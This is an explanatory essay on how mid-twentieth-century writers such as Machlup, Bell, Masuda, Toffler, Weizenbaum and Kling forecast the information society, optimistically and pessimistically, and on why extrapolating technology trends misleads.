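# Optimistic and Pessimistic Forecasts of the Information Society, and the Limits of Extrapolating Technology Trends

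## What is the information society, and what does it mean to forecast it?

An information society is one in which producing, handling and using information is the main economic and social activity. The phrase dates from the 1960s, when large organisations were buying their first computers and economists had noticed that a growing share of people worked at desks instead of on farms or factory floors. Over the following decades, economists, sociologists, engineers and government planners tried to predict what such a society would be like in 2000 and after. Some expected abundance and wider participation in public life, while others expected surveillance, degraded work and the exclusion of anyone without access to computers. Both groups usually started by observing that computing and communication were getting cheaper and spreading quickly, and extrapolated those trends decades ahead. Whether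 trends can safely be extrapolated that far is a general question about forecasting.

### Where the idea came from

People imagined a society run by experts long before there were computers. Ampuja and Koivisto (2014), in *From "Post-Industrial" to "Network Society" and Beyond*, go back to Henri de Saint-Simon, an early nineteenth-century French aristocrat who wanted industrialists, technocrats and scientists to rule. But they agree with an earlier scholar that looking for a single origin is "somewhat pointless", because the discussion started in North America, Western Europe and Japan at about the same time.

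The idea of an information society came partly from mathematics. In 1948 Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Cybernetics*, a study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, and Wiener thought that nervous systems steer themselves in much the same way. He later extended the idea to society, which he wrote "can only be understood through a study of the messages" that pass within it. In *The life and times of the information society*, a review of some 800 works, Mansell (2010) points out that Wiener's own research remained focused on how individuals process information. Later writers took from him the idea that running any large system, including a factory or a government, is largely a matter of moving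 information around.

Fritz Machlup, an Austrian-born economist at Princeton, made the first large count of knowledge production in *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962). He defined producing knowledge broadly enough to include creating "a state of knowing in anybody's mind", so he counted schoolteachers and mail clerks as producers along with physicists. He calculated that American spending on knowledge in 1958 was $136.4 billion, almost 29 per cent of gross national product (GNP) after he adjusted GNP to match his definitions.

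Education accounted for 44 per cent of that total, and communication media, from newspapers to the telephone, for 28 per cent. Information machines, including computers, accounted for 6.5 per cent, which is a little surprising for anyone who associates the information society with computers. More than $20 billion of the total was never spent, because Machlup counted the wages that high-school and college students could have earned if they had gone to work instead.

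He also counted workers, and found that knowledge-producing occupations made up 10.7 per cent of the American labour force in 1900 and 31.6 per cent in 1959. Deciding which occupations to include required judgment. He included insurance salesmen, excluded dentists, and counted half of all physicians, on the assumption that half their work consisted of advice and prescription.

Marc Porat repeated the exercise in 1977 with a different definition. He counted the information goods and services that firms sell, and also the information work that governments and ordinary firms do for their own use, such as a car maker's accounting. On that basis he put the information economy at 46 per cent of GNP in 1967. *United States Trade in the Merchandise of Information Industries*, a report from the American government's telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration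 (NTIA), gives the two results side by side. They are 17 points and nine years apart, but some of that gap comes from the change of definition. *Size, structure and growth of the US information economy* (Apte and Nath, 2007) allows a safer comparison because it uses Porat's approach throughout. It found a share of about 56 per cent in 1992 and 63 per cent in 1997. Jonscher's *Information Technology and the United States Economy* reviewed the early counts and concluded that the exact answer depends on what one calls an information product, but that roughly half of American economic activity qualified and the proportion was growing.

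The American sociologist Daniel Bell built a theory around such changes in his 1973 book, *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society: A Venture in Social Forecasting*. By a post-industrial society he meant one centred on services and theoretical knowledge instead of manufacturing. In his account, the inventors of the industrial age were gifted tinkerers who cared little for the science behind their devices. In the new society, innovation would start from theory, making universities and research institutes as important as steelworks had been. Bell also made forecasts about power that could not be derived from occupational statistics. As Ampuja and Koivisto point out, he expected scientists, engineers and economists to replace businessmen as the dominant figures, and political decisions to increasingly govern the economy.

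Japanese writers used the term "information society" earlier. In *A note on the origins of the 'information society'*, Duff, Craig and McNeill (1996) compared two accounts of its origin, one starting with Machlup's book and the other with articles in *Hōsō Asahi*, a Japanese broadcasting magazine. They found the Japanese account stronger and credited the term to the magazine's editorial staff rather than its contributors. The best known of the articles was by Tadao Umesao, an ecologist, who wrote in January 1963 of a coming "ectodermal" era of industry, a reference to the layer of an embryo that grows into the brain and nerves. The article reportedly caused a sensation, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, in *The Semiconductor Industry Moving Toward an Information Society*, dates general use of the term in Japan to the mid-1960s. Yujiro Hayashi, an economist and planner, then used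 it as the title of a popular book, *Jōhōka shakai*, in 1969.

Yoneji Masuda, a pioneer of computing in Japan, brought the idea into government. He wrote several reports for the state on how computers might change society, including *The Plan for Information Society: A National Goal toward the Year 2000* (1972). A national goal is not quite a forecast, since the people who publish one hope to help bring it about. According to the preface to Sugiyama's study of Japanese policy, few countries made information technology part of their development strategy as early or as consistently as Japan. The slogan *jōhōka*, "informatisation", also lasted. West, Dedrick and Kraemer, in *Back to the Future*, see Japan's later plans for an information superhighway as the latest product of 25 years of *jōhōka*, and as motivated by a strong desire to catch up with the United States.

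Masuda's theory, best known from his 1980 book *The Information Society as Post-Industrial Society*, held that societies had passed through hunting, agricultural and industrial stages, usually because of rapid innovation in what he called societal technology. He expected the computer to do for information what the steam engine had done for goods, creating a society he called "computopia". In the extract that New Learning Online, an education website, reprints as *Yoneji Masuda on the Information Society*, he moves from the computer to "fundamental changes in human values" in a single sentence.

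### Why scholars dispute the label

In *Theories of the Information Society*, which first appeared in the 1990s, the British sociologist Frank Webster made the best-known objection to existing definitions of the information society. Writers had defined it by its technology, economy, occupations, use of space or culture, mostly by pointing to an increase in something. Webster argued that more information does not by itself make a new kind of society. Anyone who says it does must explain how much more is needed, and why a change in amount should become a change in kind at that point.

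The early statistics lend this some support. Clerical workers grew from 3 per cent of the American labour force in 1900 to 14 per cent in 1959, so on Machlup's figures they supplied more than half of the rise in knowledge-producing occupations. One could equally describe that as the start of a knowledge society or as industrial society with much more paperwork. Some writers tried to settle the matter with a threshold, defining an information society as one where information work provides more than half of national product and half of all jobs. By Porat's measure, the United States would have fallen just short on output in 1967 and passed the threshold by 1992, but the threshold doesn't explain why a society at 51 per cent should differ in kind from one at 49.

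Bell can answer this better than the statisticians can, because his main claim was about the character of knowledge, not its quantity. If innovation once came from tinkerers and now comes from theory, then something has changed in kind. Many sociologists still thought this was not enough to rename the whole society, since ownership, inequality and the pursuit of profit looked much as before. Mansell objects in particular to the definite article in "the information society", because it suggests a single destination and leaves little room to ask which of several possible societies people would want.

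The meaning of "information" also changed over time. In *The Information Economy*, Godin (2008) traced the word through the archives of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that produces much of the world's comparative economic data. In the 1950s and 1960s, OECD officials used it to mean scientific and technical literature, and worried about an "explosion" of it. By the late 1970s they meant a group of industries. From the 1990s they meant information and communication technologies, and counted how many people used them. Even in Japan, where the idea of an information society had the most official support, a planning report from the computing body JIPDEC listed at least five weaknesses in existing theories of it, beginning with their failure to explain its several layers.

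The term can still be useful, but a forecast of "the information society" is hard to judge right or wrong until someone specifies which measurable thing is expected to change.

### Trend, effect and judgement

Popular forecasts of the information society tended not to distinguish between a technology trend, a forecast of its social effects, and a judgement of whether those effects are good or bad. This was partly because futurists tried to cover so much. In a review of futurism, Oxenfeldt (1973) observed that most futurists took the whole of society as their subject, discussing religion, weather control and the information explosion.

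Machlup kept these steps fairly distinct in the closing chapters of his book. He took the trend from data, which showed spending on electronic computers rising at 104 per cent a year in the middle 1950s. For the social effect, he argued that mechanisation and automation together would probably raise the demand for skilled workers, manual and mental, and reduce the demand for unskilled ones. Borrowing a theory from the economist Clarence Long, he added that if custom stopped the lowest wages from falling behind, some unskilled people would stay out of work even in prosperous years. Finally, he judged this prospect "rather dismal".

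A reader could accept the figures on computers and still doubt the forecast of unemployment. Machlup himself insisted that workers displaced by a machine in one industry may find similar jobs in another, and that a shift in occupations was probable, not inevitable. Another reader could accept that manual labour is declining and be glad of it. Sales records are good evidence for the trend but weak evidence for its effect, which depends on what employers, workers and governments decide to do. Nor can sales records settle whether the effect is welcome. Writers who infer social effects directly from the technology are relying on technological determinism, the view that technology by itself fixes what happens to society. Masuda often wrote as if he held this view, but Bell did not, and argued that governments had to assess and manage new technologies.

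### Some terms for forecasting

A *forecast* is a statement about the future, ideally with a date and a probability. "There is a 70 per cent chance of rain in Leeds on Saturday" is a good forecast because it has a fixed date, and anyone can check whether it rains on about seven in ten of the Saturdays given that forecast. "Computers will transform work" has neither a date nor a probability.

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. A forecast made on Tuesday for Saturday's weather has a horizon of four days. The Japanese plan of 1972 had a horizon of 28 years.

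*Extrapolation* means continuing a past trend into the future on the assumption that whatever produced it will persist. If a ten-year-old boy is 140 centimetres tall and has been growing six centimetres a year, extrapolation predicts that he will be 2.6 metres tall at thirty. The assumption fails because children stop growing. Economic series have no such obvious stopping point, and they can depart from the old trend in either direction. Someone who drew a straight line through Porat's 46 per cent for 1967 and the 56 per cent for 1992 would have expected 58 per cent in 1997, five points below what Apte and Nath found.

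The starting date matters too, especially for a young technology. Machlup calculated that American television broadcasting had grown by 77 per cent a year between 1947 and 1958. When he left out the first two years, the rate dropped to 46 per cent. He warned that new industries regularly show enormous early growth rates, and that nobody is justified in assuming a rate observed over a short period will last.

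A *scenario* is a coherent story of one way the future could go, usually without a probability. For example, a couple might work out how they would pay the rent if one of them lost a job, even if they don't think that's likely.

A *margin of error* is the range around a forecast that the forecaster expects to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Statisticians call it a prediction interval. (The margin of error in an opinion poll is slightly different, since it usually describes uncertainty about what people think now.) For example, a commuter might predict that her drive to work will take between 40 and 55 minutes, nine days out of ten. Because she has stated how often she expects to be right, she can test the margin by keeping a log. The margin is sound if about one drive in ten falls outside the range, but she was overconfident if four in ten do.

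## What did the optimists and the pessimists predict?

Few of the famous forecasts of the information society came with a date, and almost none came with a probability. The American writer Alvin Toffler explained in *The Third Wave* (1980) that he expected readers to allow for uncertainty when he wrote that something "will" happen, because stating every reservation would have made the book unreadable. Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a date for at least one forecast. According to a Spirituality & Practice review of his 1995 book *Being Digital*, he predicted that by 2005 Americans would spend more hours on the internet than watching television.

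Readers can judge most of the other forecasts only by their reasoning. Both camps started from the same trend in computing, so they differed mainly over who would benefit from it.

### From cheap computers to abundance

The optimists stressed different things, but one can piece together a common argument from their books. Computing gets cheaper, so computers spread from a few large organisations to every office and home. Almost anyone can then find information and send it to anyone else. Institutions that used to control information lose power to individuals and small groups. Better information also makes production more efficient, until material goods are so plentiful that people stop fighting over them.

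Toffler cited estimates that the output of computers had risen 10,000-fold in fifteen years, and that the cost of each function they performed had fallen 100,000-fold. If the cost figure also covers fifteen years, the cost fell by more than half each year on average. About 300,000 computers were in use in American homes, up from almost none five years earlier, and he expected them to soon cost little more than a television. He also quoted a market research firm's forecast that American spending on small, dispersed computers would rise from $300 million in 1977 to $3 billion in 1982.

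Toffler based his prediction of plentiful information partly on services that already existed. Subscribers to The Source, an early online service, could read a news wire, look up share prices, take French lessons and send each other messages. A dozen photographers in a dozen cities could discuss darkroom techniques and find each other's comments again months later. Satellites were mapping the earth, and companies were moving their files onto computers. Toffler thought this would soon produce something close to "a civilization with total recall".

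The argument so far is mostly about machines, and someone in 1980 could have checked much of it by looking at sales figures and trying The Source. The remaining steps, about power and abundance, were much harder to check.

### Would power disperse?

In the 1960s and 1970s, people usually pictured a computer as a huge machine in a secure basement, run by specialists. Such a machine gives more power to whoever owns it. Toffler thought that small computers would have the opposite effect. He considered whether Big Brother might one day watch people through their toasters and televisions, and doubted it. He argued that if thousands of separate devices contain computing power, and their users can communicate without going through a central computer, a government may find them harder to control than the old mass media. He added that the question was not yet settled.

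This argument infers where power lies from where the machines are, but the two can be in different places, as one of Toffler's own examples shows. He had visited Qube, a cable television service in Columbus, Ohio, that let subscribers bid in auctions, question politicians and vote on amateur performers by pressing buttons at home. The buttons were in living rooms all over the city, but they were connected to one company's studio and its computer.

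The British scientist Christopher Evans made a more precise argument in a book he wrote in 1978 about the coming of the microcomputer. Bergamini de Abreu (1984) quotes the main passage in *Resenha bibliográfica*, a review for a Brazilian journal of public administration. Evans expected cheap computers and thousands of communications satellites to encourage "lateral" communication between ordinary people in the 1980s and 1990s. Autocracies of the left or the right depend on tightly controlled information flowing from the top down, so lateral communication should weaken them and favour open societies. This argument at least identifies something autocrats need and explains how computers would take it away, but it assumes that autocrats couldn't learn to control the new channels too.

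John Naisbitt, an American business writer, reached a larger audience with *Megatrends* in 1982. He described American society as already moving from centralisation to decentralisation, from hierarchies to networks, and from representative to participatory democracy. Arjay Books' *Forecasting the Future*, a chapter from a textbook on technology and society, places him and Toffler among the most optimistic writers of the period.

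Masuda went furthest and gave dates for his predictions. His 1980 book divided the history of computing into four overlapping periods according to whom computers served. Governments used them for big science and national prestige from 1945 to 1970, and managers used them to raise output from 1955 to 1980. Computers would serve society as a whole from 1970 to 1990, through uses such as health care, and individuals from 1975 to 2000. The national goal would change accordingly, from gross national product to "gross national welfare" and finally to "gross national satisfaction". He expected a society devoted to the mass creation of knowledge by about 2010.

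In the extract that New Learning Online reprints, Masuda predicts that the "voluntary community" would replace the company as the main actor in such a society. Some of these communities would be local and others "informational", presumably meaning that their members shared an interest instead of a neighbourhood. People could consult the world's stores of information and even vote on global questions from home. Citizens would also take over most public administration. Bergamini de Abreu reports that Masuda thought a small professional staff could handle the rest, so bureaucrats would disappear as a privileged class, along with regulation and coercion.

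That last claim is hard to believe. Residents who run their town's water supply still have to decide what to do about a household that won't pay. Whoever decides has power over the others. Computers can speed up the vote, but they don't remove the need for enforcement.

Masuda did not think that computopia was inevitable, however. The alternative was what he called the "automated state", in which a small elite would control the important information and use computers to manage everyone else's behaviour. He meant this as the opposite of computopia, though Bergamini de Abreu took it to be another name for it. He listed unemployment, alienation and the loss of privacy among the dangers. He thought people had to choose between the two futures, and Mansell quotes his phrase that the information society would be "chosen, not given". He often wrote as if computers would transform human values on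 their own, but his forecast depended on how people used them.

This makes Masuda easier to defend as a reformer than to assess as a forecaster. In *Computopia Revisited*, Duff and Ito (2020) call his vision "realistic utopianism", meaning that it describes a feasible future society, and they urge governments to pursue an updated version. But a society can be feasible without being likely.

Fifteen years after Masuda's book, Negroponte made similar predictions about the internet. In a column for *Wired* magazine, which Elon University includes in a collection of such predictions, he wrote that digital technology could flatten organisations and decentralise control, and that the nation-state "may go away". One of his reasons was the failure of Thinking Machines, a company that built supercomputers out of many processors working in parallel and went out of business after ten years. Negroponte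 blamed this on personal computers, because customers could now link cheap machines together to do the same work. He saw the same decentralised way of thinking growing in society, especially among the young. But the failure of a supercomputer firm is weak evidence of whether states and companies will give up power, because they have interests of their own, while computers work together because someone has programmed them to.

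### Would work leave the office?

Toffler criticised the offices of his day as "symbol-factories", where managers and engineers dealt with abstract problems while a much larger group, mostly women without a union, did "endlessly routine" tasks. He noticed that attempts to reorganise offices often made them even more like factories, but he believed computers would break this pattern. To send a letter, a manager dictated it to a secretary, who typed a draft, corrected it, typed a clean copy, posted it and filed a duplicate. A word processor, which Toffler had used to write the second half of his book, could reduce all of that to one step.

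The information systems researchers Straub and Wetherbe expected even more from the machines. In their 1989 forecast, quoted in *Reading "all about" computerization* (Kling, 1990), office workers of the late 1990s have intelligent devices that listen and speak to them and handle contacts with customers and suppliers without human involvement.

Toffler's best-known prediction was that much of this work would leave the office. His argument for the "electronic cottage" was mostly about costs. More and more employees handled information instead of goods, which meant their work could be sent over a telephone line. Petrol and office space were getting more expensive, while telecommunications were getting cheaper. "At some point the curves must cross", he wrote, and then moving the work would cost less than moving the worker. He thought the biggest factories and office towers might stand half empty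 within his readers' lifetimes. A management consultant he quoted expected working from home to be widespread by the 1990s.

He had some data on both costs and jobs. A team led by Jack Nilles, with funding from the National Science Foundation, had studied 2,048 insurance workers in Los Angeles who drove 12.4 million miles a year commuting, at a cost of $2.73 million. The team estimated that commuting by car used at least 29 times as much energy as working over a telecommunications link, and that commuting by a completely full bus or train used twice as much. It also calculated that the United States would not have needed to import any petrol in 1975 if 12 to 14 per cent of urban commuters had stopped travelling. These results supported dispersal, but not necessarily the electronic cottage, because the team had assumed that people would travel to work centres in their own neighbourhoods.

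Toffler asked managers how many jobs could move into the home. A manager at a Hewlett-Packard factory in Colorado Springs with 1,700 employees guessed that 250 of the 1,000 production workers could work from home, as could half to three-quarters of the white-collar staff if the company paid for terminals. Toffler concluded that 35 to 50 per cent of the workforce could work from home, although the manager's figures give 35 to 45 per cent. An executive at a Canadian drug company put the share at 75 per cent.

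All these numbers describe what was technically possible. Toffler knew that employers and workers might not want it, and he listed many objections, including noisy children, suspicious bosses, hostile unions and couples who would rather not spend all day together. He thought that costs would eventually overcome these objections, although the change might be slow and painful. He also expected working from home to improve social life. He reasoned that commuters come home exhausted and stay in, while couples who have worked at home all day will want to go out, so restaurants, clubs and churches should flourish.

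The cost argument works only if both trends continue. Petrol has to stay expensive, and telecommunications have to become cheap and good enough to replace a conversation across a desk. The argument also assumes that travel is what mainly decides whether people work at home or in an office, but a manager may prefer to have staff where she can see them.

### Would scarcity end?

The most ambitious optimists thought that plentiful information would eventually make everything else plentiful too. Tom Stonier, a professor at the University of Bradford, ended his 1983 book on the information economy with such a forecast, which Kling quotes at length. Stonier expected a hugely expanded education system to make "everyone an aristocrat, everyone a philosopher". He thought people would stop worrying about material resources, just as people in industrial countries had stopped worrying about food. He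 argued that the industrial economy had eliminated slavery, famine and pestilence, and that the post-industrial economy would eliminate authoritarianism, war and strife. He also expected humanity to solve problems faster than new ones appeared.

Stonier's argument depends mostly on the comparison with industry, and the history is less encouraging than Stonier suggests. Slavery in the American South expanded for decades because of the industrial revolution, since the new cotton mills needed raw cotton. Ending slavery took political campaigns and, in the United States, a civil war. If slavery is the model for how authoritarianism will end, a richer economy may not be enough to end it.

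Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck focused on a narrower technology. Their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* promoted expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. A good doctor can see only so many patients, but a program containing some of her knowledge can run in any clinic. Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined uses in medicine, libraries and the home, and in helping the elderly. Kling reports that they linked all this to Adam Smith's hope of a society so prosperous that nobody would have to depend on or submit to anyone else.

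Masuda's argument was more economic. Information, unlike bread, isn't used up when people use it, so it accumulates. He expected people to produce more and more of it for themselves and add it to a common store, which they would reach through a public computer network he called the "information utility". A "synergetic economy" of joint production and shared use would then replace buying and selling, though he expected a struggle with the old economy of competition and private capital.

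Bread won't necessarily become plentiful just because information has, since people can share information without using it up and can't do the same with bread. Better information can help a farmer grow more wheat or a baker waste less flour, but both still need land, energy and labour. Negroponte conceded this point in 1995 when he observed that nobody can eat bits.

### The fear of control

Hopes and fears often appeared side by side. Sugiyama (1982), in *Toward Developing a Framework for Information Technology-Based Innovation*, reviewed more than 200 articles, mainly Japanese, and listed the expected effects of merging computers with communications. The list includes higher productivity, relief from unpleasant jobs and the dispersal of factories and homes, but also unemployment, new types of crime, the centralisation of power and a "computer-controlled society". Dispersal and centralisation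 can happen together, since a company can scatter its factories across a country and still run all of them from one headquarters, perhaps more closely than before.

David Burnham, an American journalist, mainly feared the state. In *The Rise of the Computer State* (1983), he described a contest between government agencies and the public that, as Kling puts it, was almost unalterably unequal. His worry makes sense because computers make records easier to search. When a tax office keeps its records on paper, a clerk has to fetch each file, so officials look only when they have a reason to. Once the files are on a computer, the office can search everyone's records at once and compare them with those of the police or the welfare department. The fall in prices that Toffler expected to weaken Big Brother would also make this kind of surveillance much cheaper.

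Herbert Schiller, an American scholar of communications, was more concerned about companies. In the early 1980s, according to Mansell's summary of his work, he examined how ownership of the information industries was becoming concentrated and argued that this would let the interests of capital prevail in the information society as they had before. He later wrote with Bernard Miège that information technologies held "more menace than promise". On this view, it hardly matters how many people own a computer if a handful of companies own the networks and most of the content they carry. Schiller wanted people to judge the new society by the quality of life it offered everyone.

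Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, feared instead that nobody would be in control. His book *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954 and in English a decade later. He used the word "technique" for any method that people adopt because it is efficient, including methods of administration and advertising as well as machines. Ellul argued that once one firm or country adopts a more efficient method, its rivals can hardly avoid doing the same. Each method also creates problems, which people try to solve with further methods, until efficiency becomes a goal in itself.

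Arjay Books adds that Ellul saw society following guides who were competent in little beyond narrow technical fields. He accepted that technology would raise the standard of living, but saw little else in the new age for the human spirit to celebrate. Even if Stonier had been completely right about material plenty, Ellul would not have been wrong, and it is not obvious what would count against his forecast.

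### The fear of degraded work

Harry Braverman, a metalworker turned publisher, wrote the most influential account of how computers might make work worse. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) starts from the fact that employers buy workers' time, not a fixed amount of work, and so have a reason to control how workers use it. One way is to split a skilled job into simple tasks. Managers keep the planning, and can hire lower-paid workers for the rest and supervise them more easily. Factories had done this for generations, and Braverman argued that computers allowed employers to do the same to clerks.

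The computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz extended the argument in a 1986 essay that Kling quotes. He wrote that large offices had already turned clerical work into something like factory production, and that office automation would strengthen this trend. He expected most clerks to face tighter discipline, and many professionals and managers to lose some of their independence as their work broke up into separate tasks and computers monitored how they did it. People would also have fewer chances to talk to each other directly.

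Mowshowitz and Toffler described the existing office in almost the same way, as a place of fragmented and repetitive work modelled on the factory. Toffler thought computers would end this kind of work, while Mowshowitz thought they would finish turning the office into a factory. The technology allows either outcome, because a word processor that saves a typist from retyping a letter can also count her keystrokes. Much depends on why employers buy the machines. Those who mainly want to cut the cost of handling documents may get rid of the dullest jobs, while those who mainly want control over their staff may keep those jobs and supervise them more strictly.

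Employers can want both, and they also have other motives, such as improving their products, as Kling points out in criticising Braverman. The electronic cottage would not necessarily refute Mowshowitz either. A data-entry clerk who works from home avoids the commute, but her terminal can still record her speed, and she no longer works beside colleagues she could complain to.

### The fear of exclusion

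People disagreed about whether those without computers, or without the skills to use them, would catch up. Toffler was hopeful. He pointed out that millions of adults couldn't get even simple jobs because they couldn't read the forms and instructions. If machines could speak and understand speech, a repairman could listen to directions for replacing a part. Toffler reported that forecasts of when computers would understand ordinary language ranged from five years to more than twenty.

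Negroponte also expected the problem to fade. A 1995 *New York Times* article, preserved by Elon University, reported him as saying that the real gap in future would be between the young, who were fluent with digital tools, and the old, rather than between rich and poor. In *Being Digital* he gave the example of a fifty-year-old steelworker who loses his job and, unlike his twenty-five-year-old son, may be unable to adapt. A gap of that kind should close as the son's generation grows older.

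Other writers thought that exclusion would last. Schiller worried that only a privileged few would enjoy the new technologies. In work that Mansell discusses, the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells described a "network society" in which people who belong to the dominant networks have advantages over those who don't. By 2009 he was arguing that this division was part of the society's structure, not just a delay while everyone else got connected.

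In principle, evidence could help decide between these views. If Negroponte was right, young people from poor families should do about as well with digital tools as those from rich ones. If Castells was right, the rich should keep their advantage even after both groups have computers, because they will still have better schools, better contacts and more say in how the networks run.

### The fear of weakened judgement

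Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was unsettled that some people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he criticised organisations for relying on computer systems that neither their users nor their managers understood. If nobody knows why a system recommends a decision, nobody can tell when it is wrong, and nobody feels responsible for the result. According to Pedersen and Brincker (2021), he worried most that technical ways of thinking would displace human judgement and ethics. He also feared that people would treat a system's output as fact and overlook the values built into it. Pedersen and Brincker note that he called for the courage to challenge this, which suggests he thought people could still do something about it.

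Weizenbaum made a more specific prediction about history. He called the computer an instrument for "the destruction of history" and pointed to a data bank of current events that the *New York Times* had started building, which contained whatever the newspaper's typesetting machines could easily supply. In a passage Kling quotes, Weizenbaum expected subscribers to rely on it more and more, until they stopped counting anything outside it as fact. He also expected that somebody would soon build a "supersystem" on top of it, which historians would use to infer what had really happened.

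Toffler, who looked forward to total recall, seems to contradict Weizenbaum. Yet both could be right, because Toffler was writing about how much a society stores and Weizenbaum about how much of it people consult. A student with access to a million newspaper articles may well know more about the past than one with a small library. But if she never looks beyond the articles, she will learn little about people whom reporters didn't interview.

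Toffler also thought that computers would improve people's reasoning. He argued that experts blame problems such as urban decay on causes from their own fields, because no one can keep track of more than a few factors at a time. A computer can trace the connections between hundreds of them. Weizenbaum would presumably have replied that nobody understands systems of this kind. The computer's usefulness probably depends on whether its users can check the model behind the answer.

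Theodore Roszak, an American historian, thought that the optimists were confused about information. In *The Cult of Information* (1986), he accused them of turning the word into a "godword", and insisted that a machine processing data is different from a person thinking. Arjay Books quotes his joke that, to judge by some accounts of the information economy, everyone would soon be "living on a diet of floppy disks". The joke is not entirely fair to Toffler, who had written that rich countries would keep manufacturing and would never live purely off services and information. The more serious point is that having more information does not make anyone wiser, since someone with a thousand pages of share prices still has to decide whether to buy.

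### Writers with a foot in both camps

The forecasters do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) emphasised the personal and social harm caused by rapid change. He explained that *The Third Wave* paid more attention to the harm caused by changing too slowly, and that he meant the two books to complement each other. Masuda, though an optimist, warned of an automated state. Castells was pessimistic about exclusion, but he came to think that ordinary people who broadcast their own messages might challenge the large media companies.

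Negroponte, too, was gloomier about jobs than his reputation suggests. At the end of *Being Digital* he predicted invasions of privacy, software piracy and data theft within ten years. Worst of all, he expected automated systems to take many jobs and change white-collar work as much as they had already changed the factory floor. Mowshowitz might have agreed with this forecast about work. But Negroponte remained an optimist, mainly because he thought digital technology gave people, especially the young, more power to change things.

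"Optimist" and "pessimist" therefore describe a book's overall balance better than they describe everything its author believed. The table pairs some of the clearest forecasts from each side.

| | Optimistic forecast | Pessimistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Toffler (1980): computers do away with much routine office work, and millions of people work from home. | Mowshowitz (1986): factory discipline tightens for clerks, and professionals lose some of their independence. |
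| **Power** | Masuda (1980): citizens take over most administration through voluntary communities. | Burnham (1983): government agencies use computer records to dominate the public. |
| **Knowledge** | Toffler (1980): society keeps a nearly complete memory, and computers help people to reason about complex problems. | Weizenbaum (1976): people forget what the databases leave out and rely on systems that they don't understand. |
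| **Equality** | Negroponte (1995): the main gap is between old and young, not rich and poor. | Schiller (early 1980s): the owners of the technology and a privileged few gain the most. |

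## Why did the forecasts fall into two camps?

Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949), the first book on electronic computers for a wide audience, expressed both hopes and fears about them. As the historian Thomas Haigh describes in "We Have Never Been Digital" (*Communications of the ACM*), Berkeley wrote one chapter on what thinking machines might do for people and another on how society might control them. He looked forward to automatic lawnmowers and machine translation, but also wondered what he would do when a robot made his skills worthless. By the 1980s, most of the famous books were almost entirely optimistic or almost entirely pessimistic. Scholars have attributed this split to literary convention, temperament, politics, money and the need to win support for new machines, but few tested their explanation against the others.

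### Kling's five genres

Rob Kling, who taught computer science at the University of California, Irvine, gave the fullest answer. He divided non-fiction about computerization into five genres. In the 1994 version of his paper, he stressed that a genre's conventions limit what an author can say. People who write romantic comedies have trouble dealing with boredom as a subject. Similarly, an author who wants to stir hope or anger about computers will tend to leave out whatever spoils the effect.

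*Technological utopian* writing treats some particular technology as the key to a good society. For example, it is utopian to claim that pocket computers able to understand speech will make everyone wise and prosperous, but not simply to describe such a computer. *Technological anti-utopian* writing portrays a family of technologies as making society harsher and more destructive.

The other three genres start from observation. *Social realists* watch people using computers in a real office or school and describe it in detail. *Social theorists* look for ideas that apply across many such places. One example is "reinforcement politics", the theory that organisations computerise in ways that give more influence to those who already have the most resources. Researchers who practise *analytical reduction* pick a few concepts and examine them in a new setting, often by measuring them. Starr Roxanne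 Hiltz, for instance, gave questionnaires to users of four computer conferencing systems before they started and again after a period of use. In all four, the best predictor of higher productivity was whether users had expected it beforehand. Hiltz measured productivity by asking the users, so the hopeful ones may have rated the systems more generously.

The difference between the genres is clearest when two authors write about the same product. In 1989 the reviewer Frank Derfler praised programs that could search everyone's electronic calendar and find a time for a meeting. He realised they were useless unless people kept their calendars up to date, but he proposed a technical solution, which was to make the calendar pop up over whatever else the user was doing. Jonathan Grudin, whom Kling counts as a social realist, considered who would do the updating. Managers benefit because they call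 many meetings and often have secretaries to maintain their calendars. A professional without a secretary has to do extra work, mostly for the manager's convenience, and may well stop updating the calendar.

Kling supported his scheme with selected passages and did not count how many books belonged to each genre. He also admitted that hybrids were common. Burnham's *The Rise of the Computer State* drew on dozens of interviews about real data systems, as a social realist's book would, but it mentioned no benefit of a system for tracing parents who had moved away to avoid paying child support. Shoshana Zuboff closely observed work in offices and a paper factory, and concluded that computers had degraded it in every case. Kling thought the wider research showed much more variety.

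### Four faults on both sides

Kling found four faults in utopian and anti-utopian writing. The two genres usually make opposite mistakes about the same thing.

Utopian and anti-utopian forecasts treat conflict differently. Utopians leave it out. John Sculley, then chairman of Apple, argued in 1989 that printing had set off the Renaissance and that computers could transform American education in a similar way. Kling objected that church officials had fought the spread of learning with inquisitions and excommunications, and that printing presses could not have started a cultural revolution unless important groups had also mobilised. Anti-utopians write about conflict, but in their accounts one side wins with almost no resistance. Mowshowitz, for example, did not consider that professionals might use their power at work to protect their independence.

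Both genres also simplify who has the skills. In a utopian account, people have whatever skills they need. Some anti-utopians give the skills to an elite, while another, Weizenbaum, described systems that nobody understood. Kling thought people's actual skills were much more uneven. A clerk might be excellent at word processing, need a colleague's help with a spreadsheet, and not know what to do when the printer stops working.

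Utopians usually propose more technology to solve the problems that technology causes. The American designer Buckminster Fuller thought it almost pointless to teach people to drive very cautiously, and wanted safer cars instead. Anti-utopians tend to understate a technology's value and forget the problems of whatever it replaced. When cars first became popular, people thought of them as clean because the horses they replaced left pools of manure at busy street corners.

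Kling considered the last fault, *certainty about effects*, fatal. Authors in both genres describe a possible social change as if it were bound to follow once the technology spread. Anderson and Stoneman (2009), in *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, cite later research that similarly traced failed forecasts to technological determinism, a poor grasp of social trends and the assumption that change proceeds in a straight line.

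This criticism fits some authors better than others. Stonier wrote as if a richer economy would bring an end to war, but Masuda left the outcome to human choice, and Toffler allowed for resistance to the electronic cottage. Kling quoted Toffler's most excited passages, and short quotations from a long book can make its author sound surer than he was. Kling's genres therefore describe the memorable passages better than they describe whole books, although most readers probably remembered only those passages.

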